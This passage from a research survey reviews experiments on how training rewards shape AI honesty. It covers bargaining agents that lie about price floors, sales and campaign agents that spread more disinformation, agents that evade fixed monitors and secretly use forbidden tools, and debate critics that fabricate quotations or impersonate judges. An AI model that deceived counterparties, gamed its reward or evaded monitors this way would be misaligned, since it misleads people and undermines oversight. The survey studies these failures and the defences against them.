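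These results are about prompts. Malenfant also trained the weights of open models, but only to imitate scripted play or match scripted actions, not to raise the team's score. Imitation raised team success from 0.9 to 64.7 percent for SmolLM3-3B. Qwen3-0.6B learned only part of the behaviour. Its query rate rose from 0.4 to 74.5 percent, but its teams still succeeded less than 1 percent of the time. Whether gradient training on the team's score would have found the shortcut remains untested, though the shortcut would have earned the same high reward.

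### Rewarding the route as well as the result

CREDIT (Counterfactual Replay for Evidence-Driven Information Transfer) is Malenfant's method for preventing the shortcut. It still uses GEPA to propose new prompts, but changes the training rounds and how it scores the prompts.

Each training round comes in four versions, called twins, that look identical to the two agents and differ only in which options are unsafe. Each agent's unsafe option is either its most valuable or its second most valuable, which gives four combinations. No fixed rule based on the visible values can be right in all four, so the agents have to find out which options are unsafe.

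The program also replays each twin with an agent's query replaced by an answer to its own question, and regenerates the later steps that this affects. If $R_h^{\text{query}}$ is the game score with the query in twin $h$, and $R_h^{\text{local}}$ is the best score without it, agent $i$'s credit is

$$C_i = \mathbf{1}[\text{agent } i \text{ queries in every twin}] \cdot \max\Big(0,\ \min_h \big(R_h^{\text{query}} - R_h^{\text{local}}\big)\Big)$$

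The first factor is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. An agent therefore earns credit only if its query improves the result in every twin by more than the cost of the query plus the reward the agent gave up.

Optimisation proceeds in stages. Agents learn when to query in the first, to pass on warnings accurately in the second, and to use the warnings they receive in the third. During these stages, the program supplies correct behaviour for the steps the agents haven't learned yet. The last stage removes this help and scores the complete sequence.

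With CREDIT's prompts, Muse teams and Opus teams queried, passed on the warning and succeeded in every test round of all three versions of the game. Smaller models improved less. OLMo-7B teams succeeded in 42.2 percent of standard rounds, compared with 2.9 percent under ordinary GEPA, and in 52 to 54 percent of rounds in the altered versions. Their agents queried 99 percent of the time but often failed to pass on or use what they learned.

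The twins and the staged training probably produced most of these results, and the causal credit itself may have contributed little. Suppose both agents normally query and succeed, for a score of 0.55. Without one of the queries, the score is 0.20 if the partner guesses wrongly and 0.775 if it guesses correctly. A partner that picks one of its two most valuable options will be right in some twin, so the smallest gain from the query is 0.55 − 0.775 = −0.225 and the credit is zero. All three Opus runs had zero credit in the final validation, and they passed because the score also rewards valid, complete and correct play.

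CREDIT also didn't teach the strongest models to skip unnecessary queries. When the least valuable option was always unsafe, Opus still queried in every round, although none of its queries improved the score. With these prompts, the agents kept to the route that Malenfant intended, but they also requested information they didn't need. To use the method elsewhere, a developer would have to know in advance which route the team should take and be able to change the hidden facts without changing anything the agents can see.

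## What rewards for bargaining and competing do to honesty

In Malenfant's game, both agents gained when the team succeeded. When agents bargain or compete for customers, each earns more by doing better than someone else, and making a false statement can be an easy way to do that.

Suppose a seller could get 1 dollar for a bag of rice elsewhere, and a buyer could get the same bag elsewhere for 2 dollars. Any price in between leaves both better off. The seller's normalised utility is its share of the possible gain,

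$$U_S = \frac{p - v_S}{v_B - v_S}$$

where $p$ is the price, $v_S$ the seller's floor and $v_B$ the buyer's limit. At 1.50 dollars the seller earns 0.5. If it overstates its floor and the price rises to 1.60, it earns 0.6. Suppose GRPO compares four attempts, and the seller misstates its floor in two of them. The rewards are 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Nothing in the reward depends on truth, so the update makes the false claim more likely.

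A false claim can also lose the sale. If honest sellers always close at 1.50 dollars, lying raises their average reward only if it causes fewer than one deal in six to fail. The incentive to lie also depends on who gets the credit. If both agents received the sum of their utilities, every deal would be worth 1 at any price, and the seller would gain nothing by misstating its floor. But sharing a reward removes the incentive to lie only between the agents who share it. A team of sales agents rewarded jointly for revenue would still gain by misleading customers.

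### How untrained models bargain

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) tested both untrained and trained models in a game of this kind. In each round, the buyer and the seller simultaneously send a message and a price. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. If they reach no deal within six rounds, both earn zero. The buyer's limit is always above the seller's floor, so a missed deal forfeits a possible gain.

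The game has four information conditions: both agents know both prices, only the seller does, only the buyer does, or each knows only its own. An agent that doesn't know the other's price knows the range it comes from. GPT-5.2 then reads the conversation, with both true prices in view, and rates honesty from 0 to 4:

- 0: the agent lies outright about its own price limit.
- 1: it makes misleading claims that are technically true.
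- 2: it withholds information that would hurt its interests, without lying or misleading.
- 3: it is fairly open but still pursues its own interest.
- 4: it helps the other side even against its own interest.

Five untrained models all averaged below 2 for honesty. When one agent knew both prices, its average honesty was between 1.01 and 1.26, depending on the model and the role. In one trial, a seller played by Claude Opus 4.7 said it couldn't go below $2.30 for a loaf of bread, although its floor was $1.32.

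This dishonesty didn't lead to better deals. Game theory predicts that the better-informed side should get most of the surplus (the gap between the two limits), but with every model the less-informed side did. When only the Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller knew both limits, it got 29 percent of the surplus and the buyer got 70. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the uninformed agent opened with an ambitious offer and the informed one conceded towards it.

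Lying does seem to help negotiators slightly in a larger test. In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), thirteen models negotiated against one another in scenarios from business-school courses. Always lying to an opponent that never lied was associated with a share of the surplus about 3.2 percentage points larger. This is a correlation, but reinforcement learning can exploit small differences. Models also often lied more when price was the only issue, where, as Zhu and colleagues point out, claims about costs and rival quotes are hard to check. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lie rate was 50.4 percent in price-only negotiations and 23.3 percent in negotiations over several issues.

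### Training for a better price

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B in three ways: only the buyer against a frozen seller, only the seller against a frozen buyer, and one adapter that played both roles against itself. Each agent's reward was its own normalised utility, or zero if there was no deal. They used GRPO and CISPO, a related method that limits how much weight a token can get but lets every token contribute to the update.

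The table compares trained and untrained agents on identical bargains. The price change is expressed as a fraction of the surplus, and a positive number is better for the seller. Agents trained in one role knew both prices in these bargains. In the joint rows, both sides used the trained policy and each knew only its own price.

| Training | Change in price | Change in honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer only, GRPO | −0.45 | Buyer −0.35 |
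| Buyer only, CISPO | −0.46 | Buyer −0.36 |
| Seller only, GRPO | +0.35 | Seller −0.44 |
| Seller only, CISPO | +0.47 | Seller −0.72 |
| Joint, GRPO | +0.15 | Seller −0.24, buyer +0.02 |
| Joint, CISPO | +0.23 | Seller −0.43, buyer −0.12 |

Every trained agent but one became significantly less honest by the judge's ratings, even though the training did not reward deception as such. The exception was the jointly trained GRPO buyer, whose score hardly changed. Honesty still fell when rewards were not converted into ranks before computing advantages, by 0.30 for the GRPO buyer but only 0.18 for the CISPO buyer.

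The CISPO seller pushed the average price above the buyer's limit. The frozen buyer had earned 0.63 of the surplus before and now lost money on average. But the seller closed 28 percentage points fewer deals, so its utility rose by only 0.18. The GRPO seller raised the price less and lost fewer deals, and its utility rose by 0.31.

Jointly training a single policy to play both buyer and seller favoured the seller and reduced the number of deals. Each side learned to increase its own share, but together they earned less of the available surplus. With CISPO, the two trained agents earned 0.831 of it when only the buyer knew both prices, while untrained agents earned 0.900. The shortfall was 0.08 when neither knew the other's price, and it was largest, at 0.14, when the jointly trained policy sold to an untrained buyer.

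### Bland messages, harder offers

Training hardly changed the agents' language. In one published pair of bargains over salt, the buyer's limit was 6.17 dollars and the seller's floor was 4.52. Both sellers opened by mentioning a fair price, but the untrained one asked for 5.50, while the jointly trained one said it wanted "a fair price that benefits both parties" and asked for 7.00. The trained seller's sale closed at 6.50, above the buyer's limit. The judge gave the untrained seller 2 for honesty and the trained one 0, the score for an outright lie about its floor.

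Neither opening message mentions a floor. The trained pair reached their deal in the second round, so the lie may have come then, but the judge may also have treated an extreme offer as a dishonest one. Two other results raise the same doubt about the judge's scores. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained only the buyer, the frozen seller's honesty score also fell, by 0.07 to 0.12. When they trained only the seller with GRPO, the frozen buyer's score for credulity (how readily it accepted the seller's claims) rose by 0.46. A frozen agent can react to different messages, but a judge that sees both true prices may also rate a buyer as credulous because it overpaid. The experiment is strong evidence that rewarding an agent's own profit can produce bargaining that harms the other side, and weaker evidence that it produces more false statements.

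A buyer that announces its limit gives away much of its bargaining power, so the scale scores silence as 2, the neutral midpoint. Silence alone therefore can't bring an average below 2. But a score of 1 covers much ordinary sales talk, so a lower average could reflect more sales talk or more outright lies. A fall of 0.35 could mean only that about a third of the bargains moved down one level.

The small model may explain the bland language. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained only Qwen3-8B and switched off its extended reasoning to save compute. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 30-billion-parameter buyer that reasons privately before each message. Its reward was also its share of the surplus, with a penalty of −1 for offering more than its budget. In the first 12 iterations, it learned to open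 with much lower offers. Many negotiations then ended without a deal, until it learned to support its low offers with persuasion. It eventually obtained more surplus than models over ten times its size. Liu, Chen and colleagues tracked prices, deals and budget violations during training, but not honesty, so we can't tell how much of the persuasion was true.

All these bargains are one-off, which removes a major reason to be honest. In the rice example, a false claim gains the seller 0.1. If a seller caught lying lost the next sale, worth 0.5, lying would benefit it on average only when the chance of getting caught was below 20 percent.

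### Competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), agents compete for the approval of a simulated audience. GPT-4o-mini plays 20 people, each with a different biography. Each person reads two versions of a sales pitch, campaign statement or social-media post, explains their reaction and picks a favourite.

El and Zou used rejection fine-tuning and text feedback rather than GRPO or another policy-gradient method. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate whichever version most of the audience preferred, including the reasoning behind it, and the losing version is discarded. This is similar to a policy-gradient update with an advantage of 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser, except that all the examples come from the model before training. In text feedback, the model also learns to predict what the audience members thought.

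The abstract reports a 6.3 percent increase in sales with 14.0 percent more deceptive marketing. In elections, a 4.9 percent gain in vote share came with 22.3 percent more disinformation and 12.5 percent more populist rhetoric. On social media, a 7.5 percent increase in engagement came with 188.6 percent more disinformation and 16.3 percent more encouragement of harmful behaviour. The sales figures combine results from two training methods, and the election figures combine results from two models. The gains in "sales" and "votes" are the trained model's win rates against the untrained model, in percentage points above 50 percent.

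The table matches each gain with the false claims of the same model, using text feedback throughout. GPT-4o checked the messages for false claims.

| Task | Model | Wins above 50 percent | Messages with false claims, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen3-8B | 0.5 points | 0.9 percent | 1.3 percent |
| Sales | Llama-3.1-8B | 5.9 points | 2.3 percent | 2.6 percent |
| Elections | Qwen3-8B | 3.0 points | 5.7 percent | 7.2 percent |
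| Elections | Llama-3.1-8B | 4.9 points | 5.1 percent | 6.4 percent |
| Social media | Qwen3-8B | 7.5 points | 1.7 percent | 4.8 percent |
| Social media | Llama-3.1-8B | 2.4 points | 7.8 percent | 5.5 percent |

Most of the absolute changes are small. In sales, Qwen made about four more misleading pitches out of 1,024. Some of the false claims are also minor, such as describing a watch case as silicone when the product description doesn't name the material. But across both methods and all the kinds of harmful content that El and Zou measured, the rate rose in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though the prompts told the models to stay truthful.

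The pattern was less consistent with a second audience, whose members had demographic profiles instead of biographies. On average, misleading sales claims still increased by 18 percent and populist rhetoric by 19 percent, but election disinformation didn't change and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. The gains in persuasiveness carried over to people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 56.2 percent of 925 comparisons. However, they chose between descriptions without receiving the product, so the result doesn't reflect how buyers would react to discovering that the case isn't silicone.

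### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Evolving Deception* that deception increased without any weight updates. Two agents bid for a contract, and each has a private description of what it can really do. A client, played by GPT-4o, chooses between them based only on what they say. After one session, an agent reads the transcript, writes down a lesson and rewrites its own instructions. This method resembles the prompt optimisers described earlier.

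When the instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception, GPT-5's win rate rose from 6 to 48 percent after one rewrite, and the share of its turns containing a deceptive claim rose from 64 to 78 percent. For Qwen3-Max, wins rose from 8 to 44 percent and deceptive turns from 52 to 68 percent. Both models had made at least one false claim in about nine out of ten sessions before the rewrite, so rewriting mostly increased an existing habit.

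Ying and colleagues conclude that deception wins under competition, but agents they guided towards honesty also won often. Gemini 2.5 Pro won every session with this guidance, but about 40 percent of its turns still contained deceptive claims. It made more than 5 such claims per session, compared with about 3.7 without the guidance. Ying and colleagues interpret the increase as more intense rhetoric, but by their own definition the measure counts deceptive claims. The guided agents were therefore not honest, and the experiment doesn't show how well honest agents would do.

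A false statement may also come from ignorance. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tests for this in customer service. Before each conversation, the model must correctly state what the customer is entitled to, such as a refund to their card. It receives a business reason to deny the entitlement only after doing so. Eighteen models differed widely in how often they made false claims under this pressure. Fine-tuning for honesty significantly reduced the rate, but no reward aligned with the company's interests raised it by more than noise.

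This result counts against the idea that any commercial reward makes a model lie more. The customers in this test remember earlier conversations and trust the agent less after catching a false claim, so lying may be less profitable than in a one-off sale. But training that graded deception made the model's remaining lies more successful in the control conversations, which had no business incentive. A developer who only counted lies would miss that change.

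### Rewarding a true impression

If a reward for profit can make an agent less honest, a developer can add honesty to the reward. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, measure what the listener ends up believing. Let $\phi$ be the list of true facts, coded as 0 or 1, and let $b_0$ and $b_n$ be the listener's beliefs before and after the speaker's $n$ messages. Their measure, belief misalignment, is

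$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(\lVert \phi - b_n \rVert_1 - \lVert \phi - b_0 \rVert_1\Big)$$

where the double bars mean the sum of the errors over all the facts. Suppose a house is small and has no garage, and a buyer starts out 50 percent sure that it is spacious and 50 percent sure that it has a garage. The total error is 1.0. If the seller calls the house spacious in its only message, and the buyer becomes 90 percent sure of that, the error rises to 1.4 and the misalignment is 0.4. The seller's silence about the garage adds nothing. The measure thus catches true statements that mislead, but treats withholding information as neutral, as the bargaining scale does.

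Abdulhai and colleagues compared five measures with people's ratings of deception in 60 dialogues. Belief misalignment, which uses a language model to estimate the listener's beliefs, had the highest correlation, at 0.79. The other four had correlations of 0.58 to 0.74.

They then used PPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to reduce belief misalignment when selling a house. On their normalised scale, misalignment fell to 0.11 from 0.42 in the model they started with. The standard instruction-tuned version scored 0.49, and the 77.6 percent reduction they report is relative to that version. Prompting was less dependable. A 70-billion-parameter Llama instructed to be truthful scored 0.75.

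The trained seller's task reward fell from 0.52 to 0.40. The training itself, rather than the honesty, may have caused much of this loss, because a model that Abdulhai and colleagues trained with another method to maximise task reward alone also scored 0.40. Training a model to imitate a filtered set of dialogues reduced misalignment to 0.25 and kept the task reward at 0.52. The researchers trained and tested these models only on the house sale, so it is unclear whether the honesty would carry over to other negotiations.

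### Training a monitor alongside the agent

Abdulhai and colleagues could compare beliefs with a list of facts. For open-ended tasks, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, add a second language model as a monitor. They trace deception to rewards that depend only on the final result, which an agent can improve through steps that the evaluator never sees. In their method, called e-PoG, the monitor reads the entire run and either accuses the agent of deception, quoting evidence, or reports that it found none. A third model, a frozen verifier, decides whether the evidence supports the monitor's claim. The agent's reward is

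$$R_{\text{task}} - \lambda V$$

where $V$ is the verifier's score for a supported accusation and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The monitor earns $V$ and is trained more quickly than the agent, so that it can keep up with new ways of cheating.

Suppose honest work succeeds 45 percent of the time and cheating always does. With $\lambda = 1.2$ and a score of 1 for each proven accusation, an agent that gets caught with probability $q$ has an expected reward of $1 - 1.2q$ from cheating. This is lower than the expected reward from honest work once the monitor catches more than 46 percent of cheating. A penalty can therefore deter cheating even when detection is imperfect, provided that it rarely falls on honest agents.

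Li, Liu and colleagues tested this in two settings. In role-play, an agent with a hidden motive or mistake has to answer a user's questions about it. In SearchQA, an agent that should search for answers can also use a forbidden tool that reveals them. Each cell below gives percentages for Gemma-3-4B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, in that order.

| Measure | Untrained | Trained for the task only | Trained with e-PoG |
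|---|---|---|---|
| Deception in role-play | 88 / 81 / 69 | 93 / 77 / 31 | 6 / 9 / 7 |
| Use of the forbidden tool in SearchQA | 0.2 / 0.9 / 0.1 | 99.7 / 99.9 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Success in SearchQA without the tool | 16 / 28 / 33 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 38 / 47 / 47 |

Task-only training clearly drove deception to nearly 100 percent only in SearchQA, though Li, Liu and colleagues write that it did so in all their tasks. In role-play, it reduced deception for both Qwen models. Most of the cheating in SearchQA was open, and the agents passed off the forbidden tool's answers as ordinary search results in only 5 to 15 percent of cases. Still, models that had almost never used the tool came to depend on it completely. With e-PoG, they stopped using it and answered more questions honestly than before any training.

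A fixed monitor could increase deception. Qwen3-8B deceived in 80 percent of role-plays after training against a fixed monitor that gave only a verdict, compared with 31 percent after training with no monitor. Deception fell at first, but then the agent found wording that the monitor missed, and training reinforced it. Training the monitor as well prevented this, even when a 3-billion-parameter monitor supervised the 8-billion-parameter agent. Debate has a similar risk, because a debater can learn which false arguments its judge accepts.

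The verifier remains a weak point. Li, Liu and colleagues prove that the agent stays honest despite moderate verifier errors if the penalty is large enough. In SearchQA, when they removed the verifier's written reasoning, the verifier rejected 87 percent of valid accusations, and the agent went back to using the forbidden tool almost every time. When they removed a simple check that quoted evidence appeared in the transcript, the verifier accepted half of the monitor's invalid claims, and the agent again cheated almost every time.

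The method also requires evidence that is available to the monitor. In a bargaining experiment, the training program can give the monitor the seller's true floor. A company that trains on real negotiations could do the same for its own agent, but it usually couldn't check the other side's claims about their costs.

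## Training models to debate before a weaker judge

The monitor in e-PoG could deter deception only because a verifier could check its evidence. As models improve, the person or model that sets the reward may understand a task less well than the agent doing it. Debate is a proposed way to train models when this happens. One model gives an answer, a second argues against it, and a weaker judge decides who is right. The debaters play a zero-sum game, so one gains exactly what the other loses, whereas the agents in MAPoRL earn rewards by improving one another's answers.

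### Why an honest debater might win

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, present the reasoning as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Suppose a model writes a long research report that the judge can't check. An opponent attacks the step it considers weakest, the first model defends that step with several smaller claims, and the opponent attacks the weakest of those. They continue until the disputed claim is simple enough for the judge to check. If the conclusion is wrong, some step must be wrong, and so must one of the claims that support it, so a skilled opponent can trace the error to a claim the judge can check. The judge sees only one path through the argument, but it is informative because both sides chose it carefully. If false answers lose to good opponents, a model trained this way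 should learn to give true ones.

Honesty has a narrow meaning here. A model is honest if its answers are correct. Even in this sense, the conclusion depends on several assumptions:

- **Equilibrium.** Training has to come close to a global equilibrium, where neither debater could earn more with any other policy. It may stop somewhere worse, as the agents in Peshkin and colleagues' game could have. A capable model might also avoid trying certain arguments so that training never reinforces them, which Buhl and colleagues call exploration hacking. They don't yet know how to rule this out.
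- **Judge.** Random mistakes should average out over training. Systematic ones, such as a weakness for emotional appeals, give the debaters something to exploit.
- **Computation.** A dishonest debater might use an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither side can find in a reasonable time. The opponent may know that the conclusion is false and still be unable to say why.
- **Stability.** Protocols that avoid obfuscated arguments tend to work only if small errors in the supporting claims don't reverse the conclusion.

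Even if all of this holds, the argument limits only the share of wrong answers, so it suits uses where a few mistakes do little harm. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can make a strong safety case of this kind yet.

Theorists have since made progress on the computational assumptions. The protocol Buhl and colleagues had in mind guarantees honesty only on average over many questions, and it needs an opponent that has found the right reply to each dishonest strategy. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) introduces a protocol in which honesty is the best strategy on every question, whatever the opponent does.

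Suppose a model claims that most papers in a field support an assumption, and says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, at most half do, so the model has misdescribed at least one sixth of the papers. An opponent that picks at random from the papers the model called supportive finds a misdescribed one with probability at least (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4. But if the model says that 50 papers out of 99 are supportive, a single error would overturn the claim, and the opponent might have to check all 50 to find it. The new protocol lets the opponent win by showing that so few errors would overturn a claim.

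The guarantee requires many debates when arguments are deep. With a 1 in 4 chance of success at each of three levels, a single debate exposes the lie 1 time in 64, so reaching a 95 percent chance of exposing it takes about 190 debates. Li, Xun and colleagues prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgement as a black box.

These results describe the best strategies, not how a model would learn them, so a game with an honest equilibrium doesn't necessarily train honest debaters. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026), the debaters don't know the judge's standards and have to infer them from verdicts. The paper constructs cases in which opposing debaters can never learn the right answers, although cooperating debaters would learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. In some problems, a learner makes $d$ mistakes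 when the judge is always right, but with $k$ wrong verdicts the number of mistakes grows in proportion to $d \times k$. These are worst cases, and language models may do better.

### Google DeepMind's experiment

Early training experiments gave the debaters a text that the judge couldn't read. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first to show that training models to win such debates helps the judge choose the right answer. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) evolved debaters' prompts without changing any weights, and found that prompts that won more debates also led to more accurate verdicts. In one example run, though, deceptive strategies overtook rational ones in the last two of 20 generations.

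Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind removed this difference in information in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model supplies the reward. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The judge could solve about 67 percent of the problems by itself. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

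The same policy, with the same weights, writes a solution as the generator and a critique of it as the critic. It reasons privately before writing each one, and the judge sees only the solution and the critique. The judge then votes eight times on whether the generator's final answer is correct. The generator's reward $r$ is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic receives $1 - r$. If six of the eight votes favour the generator, it receives 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. The answer key is used only to measure the results, never in training.

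The method assigns credit to one randomly chosen turn at a time, much as C3 does, so it compares each critique only with other critiques of the same solution.

The table gives the highest accuracy on problems held back from training.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, without a critic | 72.6 percent | 3 |
| Judge, with a critic | 74.7 percent | 4 |
| Answer key | 77.3 percent | 1 |

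The critic closed about 45 percent of the gap between training on the judge's opinion and training on the true answers. The two-point gain is small, and the statistics overstate its certainty because they treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising after the peak while accuracy fell. The generator learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge or the critic, and these appeared in about 90 percent of its solutions by 30 percent of the way through training. The judge's own explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's reliability as the correlation between its verdicts and the truth, which is 0 for a judge that accepts good and bad answers equally often. This correlation declined steadily without a critic. Training with a critic kept it stable for much longer and held accuracy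 near its peak. A developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training, so this stability would matter more than the two points.

Debate was slower to train, partly because only half of each batch was used to improve the solutions. But two remedies that needed less compute failed. Asking the judge to compare two solutions led to faster reward hacking than asking it to judge one at a time, and making the generator write numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy.

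### How the critic learned to win

The result depends on a word limit for critiques. In preliminary runs without one, the critic wrote increasingly long critiques and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post with the same title as the paper, report that accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but leave a critic less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

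The default prompt told the critic to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often confirmed them, but by the end it rarely did, because the reward favoured objecting. If the judge would accept a correct solution unanimously, an honest critic earns 0, while a critic whose quibble wins one vote in eight earns 0.125. The trained critic pointed out steps that the generator had skipped, but it also complained about ambiguities in the question, such as whether the numbers had to be real. A different prompt, which asked for the strongest evidence against the solution, led to the same behaviour.

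The critic behaved worse when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The critic relied mostly on bluffs. It invented quotations from the solution, falsely accused the generator of misreading the question, and stressed its claims in bold and capital letters. The judge was easily swayed. When the generator could reply, it used capitals and accusations too.

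Nevertheless, the generator became more accurate with this critic than without one, and more accurate still when it could reply. With a reply, the generator trained under the weakened judge was almost as accurate as the one trained under the normal judge with only a critique.

The critic seems able to recognise a correct solution, so the problem probably lies elsewhere. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues froze the generator and rewarded the critic for classifying solutions correctly, and it learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the true verdict, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was noisy or hard to sway, even with arguments for the truth.

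### A useful critic that lies

A dishonest critic can improve the generator because the generator doesn't need fair verdicts. It needs correct solutions to earn more than wrong ones. Suppose the judge's average share of favourable votes is as follows, in three invented cases:

| Critic | Correct solution | Wrong solution | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Bluffs, but does better when there is a real error | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
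| Wins whatever the solution says | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

In the second case, the critic talks the judge out of many correct verdicts, but the generator has four times as much to gain from being right. An attack that lowers every solution's reward by the same amount acts like a baseline and does no harm. In the third case, the critic wins regardless of the solution, so the generator learns nothing about mathematics. Something like this probably happened in the runs without a word limit. The training helps as long as the critic's lies are less persuasive against correct solutions than against wrong ones, but the critic's reward doesn't ensure this.

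Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept a lying critic as part of the design. They compare it to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible regardless of the facts, and they keep only the generator's first answer at deployment. By that standard, the experiment succeeded. They were less happy with the quality of the arguments, which included demands that the judge rule against a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw".

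The comparison with an attorney is weaker when both roles share weights, because the model keeps what it learned from writing the critic's text even after that text is discarded. Brown-Cohen and Kenton hope that debate will stop models from learning to cheat in training and then cheating more generally, but here training rewards fabricated quotations and updates the weights that both roles share. The model may fabricate quotations only when given the critic's prompt, but the experiment didn't test this, and Kenton and colleagues leave the effects on deception to future work. Separate weights would avoid the problem but use more memory.

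Good team results are therefore poor evidence that each member behaves well. The reverse experiment also supports this. Kenton and colleagues told the generator to give wrong answers, but training overrode the instruction, and accuracy reached about its usual peak. In the runs with the weakened judge, they also told the critic to mislead the judge. The critic did so, and training didn't correct this, but the generator still reached roughly the same accuracy. In both roles, the model learned whatever won votes, which overrode a harmful instruction to the generator and an instruction to the critic to be honest.

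### Whether the critic has to learn too

Kenton and colleagues compare their work with a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge. In that study, too, the generator became more accurate while the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. But the judge became less reliable during training, whereas debate kept it stable in the DeepMind experiment. Kenton and colleagues point out that Wells and colleagues' model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, could already solve most of its problems, and think this is why Wells and colleagues weakened it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. The DeepMind model had more mathematics left to learn. No experiment has varied these features one at a time, so the word limits may also explain part of the difference.

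It is less clear whether the critic needs training. Instead of training models, the research group Arcadia Alignment (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each of 28 questions in programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs, and 50 critiques of each solution. The group then selected the solutions and critiques that did best with the judge. On the programming questions, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone favored more convincing but less accurate ones. Adding a critic removed this effect. Selecting the most damaging critiques made essentially no further difference on any of the three tasks, although the method couldn't detect small effects.

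In DeepMind's preliminary runs, by contrast, frozen critics did no better than having no critic, and Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic must learn alongside the generator. The results may differ because Arcadia's generator could only choose among solutions that an untrained model had written, whereas a generator in training can discover a trick that works on every question, such as impersonating the judge, and keep using it against a critic that never adapts. Deception rose against a fixed monitor in Li, Liu and colleagues' experiments for a similar reason.

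### When a critique helps a weak judge

A critique helps only if the judge can use it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, examined this on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles, without training any models. A stronger model proposed an answer, and a weaker one judged whether it was correct. In the debates, a copy of the stronger model also agreed or disagreed with the answer, so neither had to argue against its own assessment. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, only the proposer argued, in favor of its answer.

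The gains below are in macro-F1, a score that counts correct and incorrect answers equally, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking in a sample of its correct verdicts.

| Debater and judge | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B, programming | 14.0 | 99 percent | 98 percent |
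| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, puzzles | 14.0 | 88 percent | 91 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, puzzles | 15.7 | 100 percent | 100 percent |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B, programming | 1.4 (not significant) | 82 percent | 31 percent |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, programming | −0.2 (not significant) | 67 percent | 53 percent |

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated its objections as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critique as if it were evidence. With a simpler prompt, the first gain was only 7.3 points. Debate helped mostly by stopping judges from approving wrong answers, which is the more dangerous error in training because it rewards bad work. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's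 first message.

Five pairings are too few to establish which condition matters most. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), an updated account by the same researchers that adds mathematics, attributes the result to the judge being above a threshold of capability. A judge that checks claims may simply be a more capable judge. Either way, the critics in this study had no incentive to mislead, unlike DeepMind's critic, which could most easily fool a judge that accepts its claims without checking them.

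### Critics with no judge to persuade

One way to remove the temptation is to reward the critic for being right. Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MADA-RL*, do this in a cooperative form of debate. Three generators answer a mathematics problem, and three critics read their answers and write their own. A program compares every answer with the true one, so persuasion earns nothing. A critic's advantage is

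$$A_C = 2\,(R_{\text{acc}} - \text{acc}_G) + R_{\text{len}}$$

where $R_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 if the critic's answer is correct and 0 if not, $\text{acc}_G$ is the share of generators that were correct, and $R_{\text{len}}$ is a small term that favours brevity. If all three generators were wrong, a correct critic gets +2 before the length term. If all three were right, it gets 0 for agreeing and −2 for introducing a mistake.

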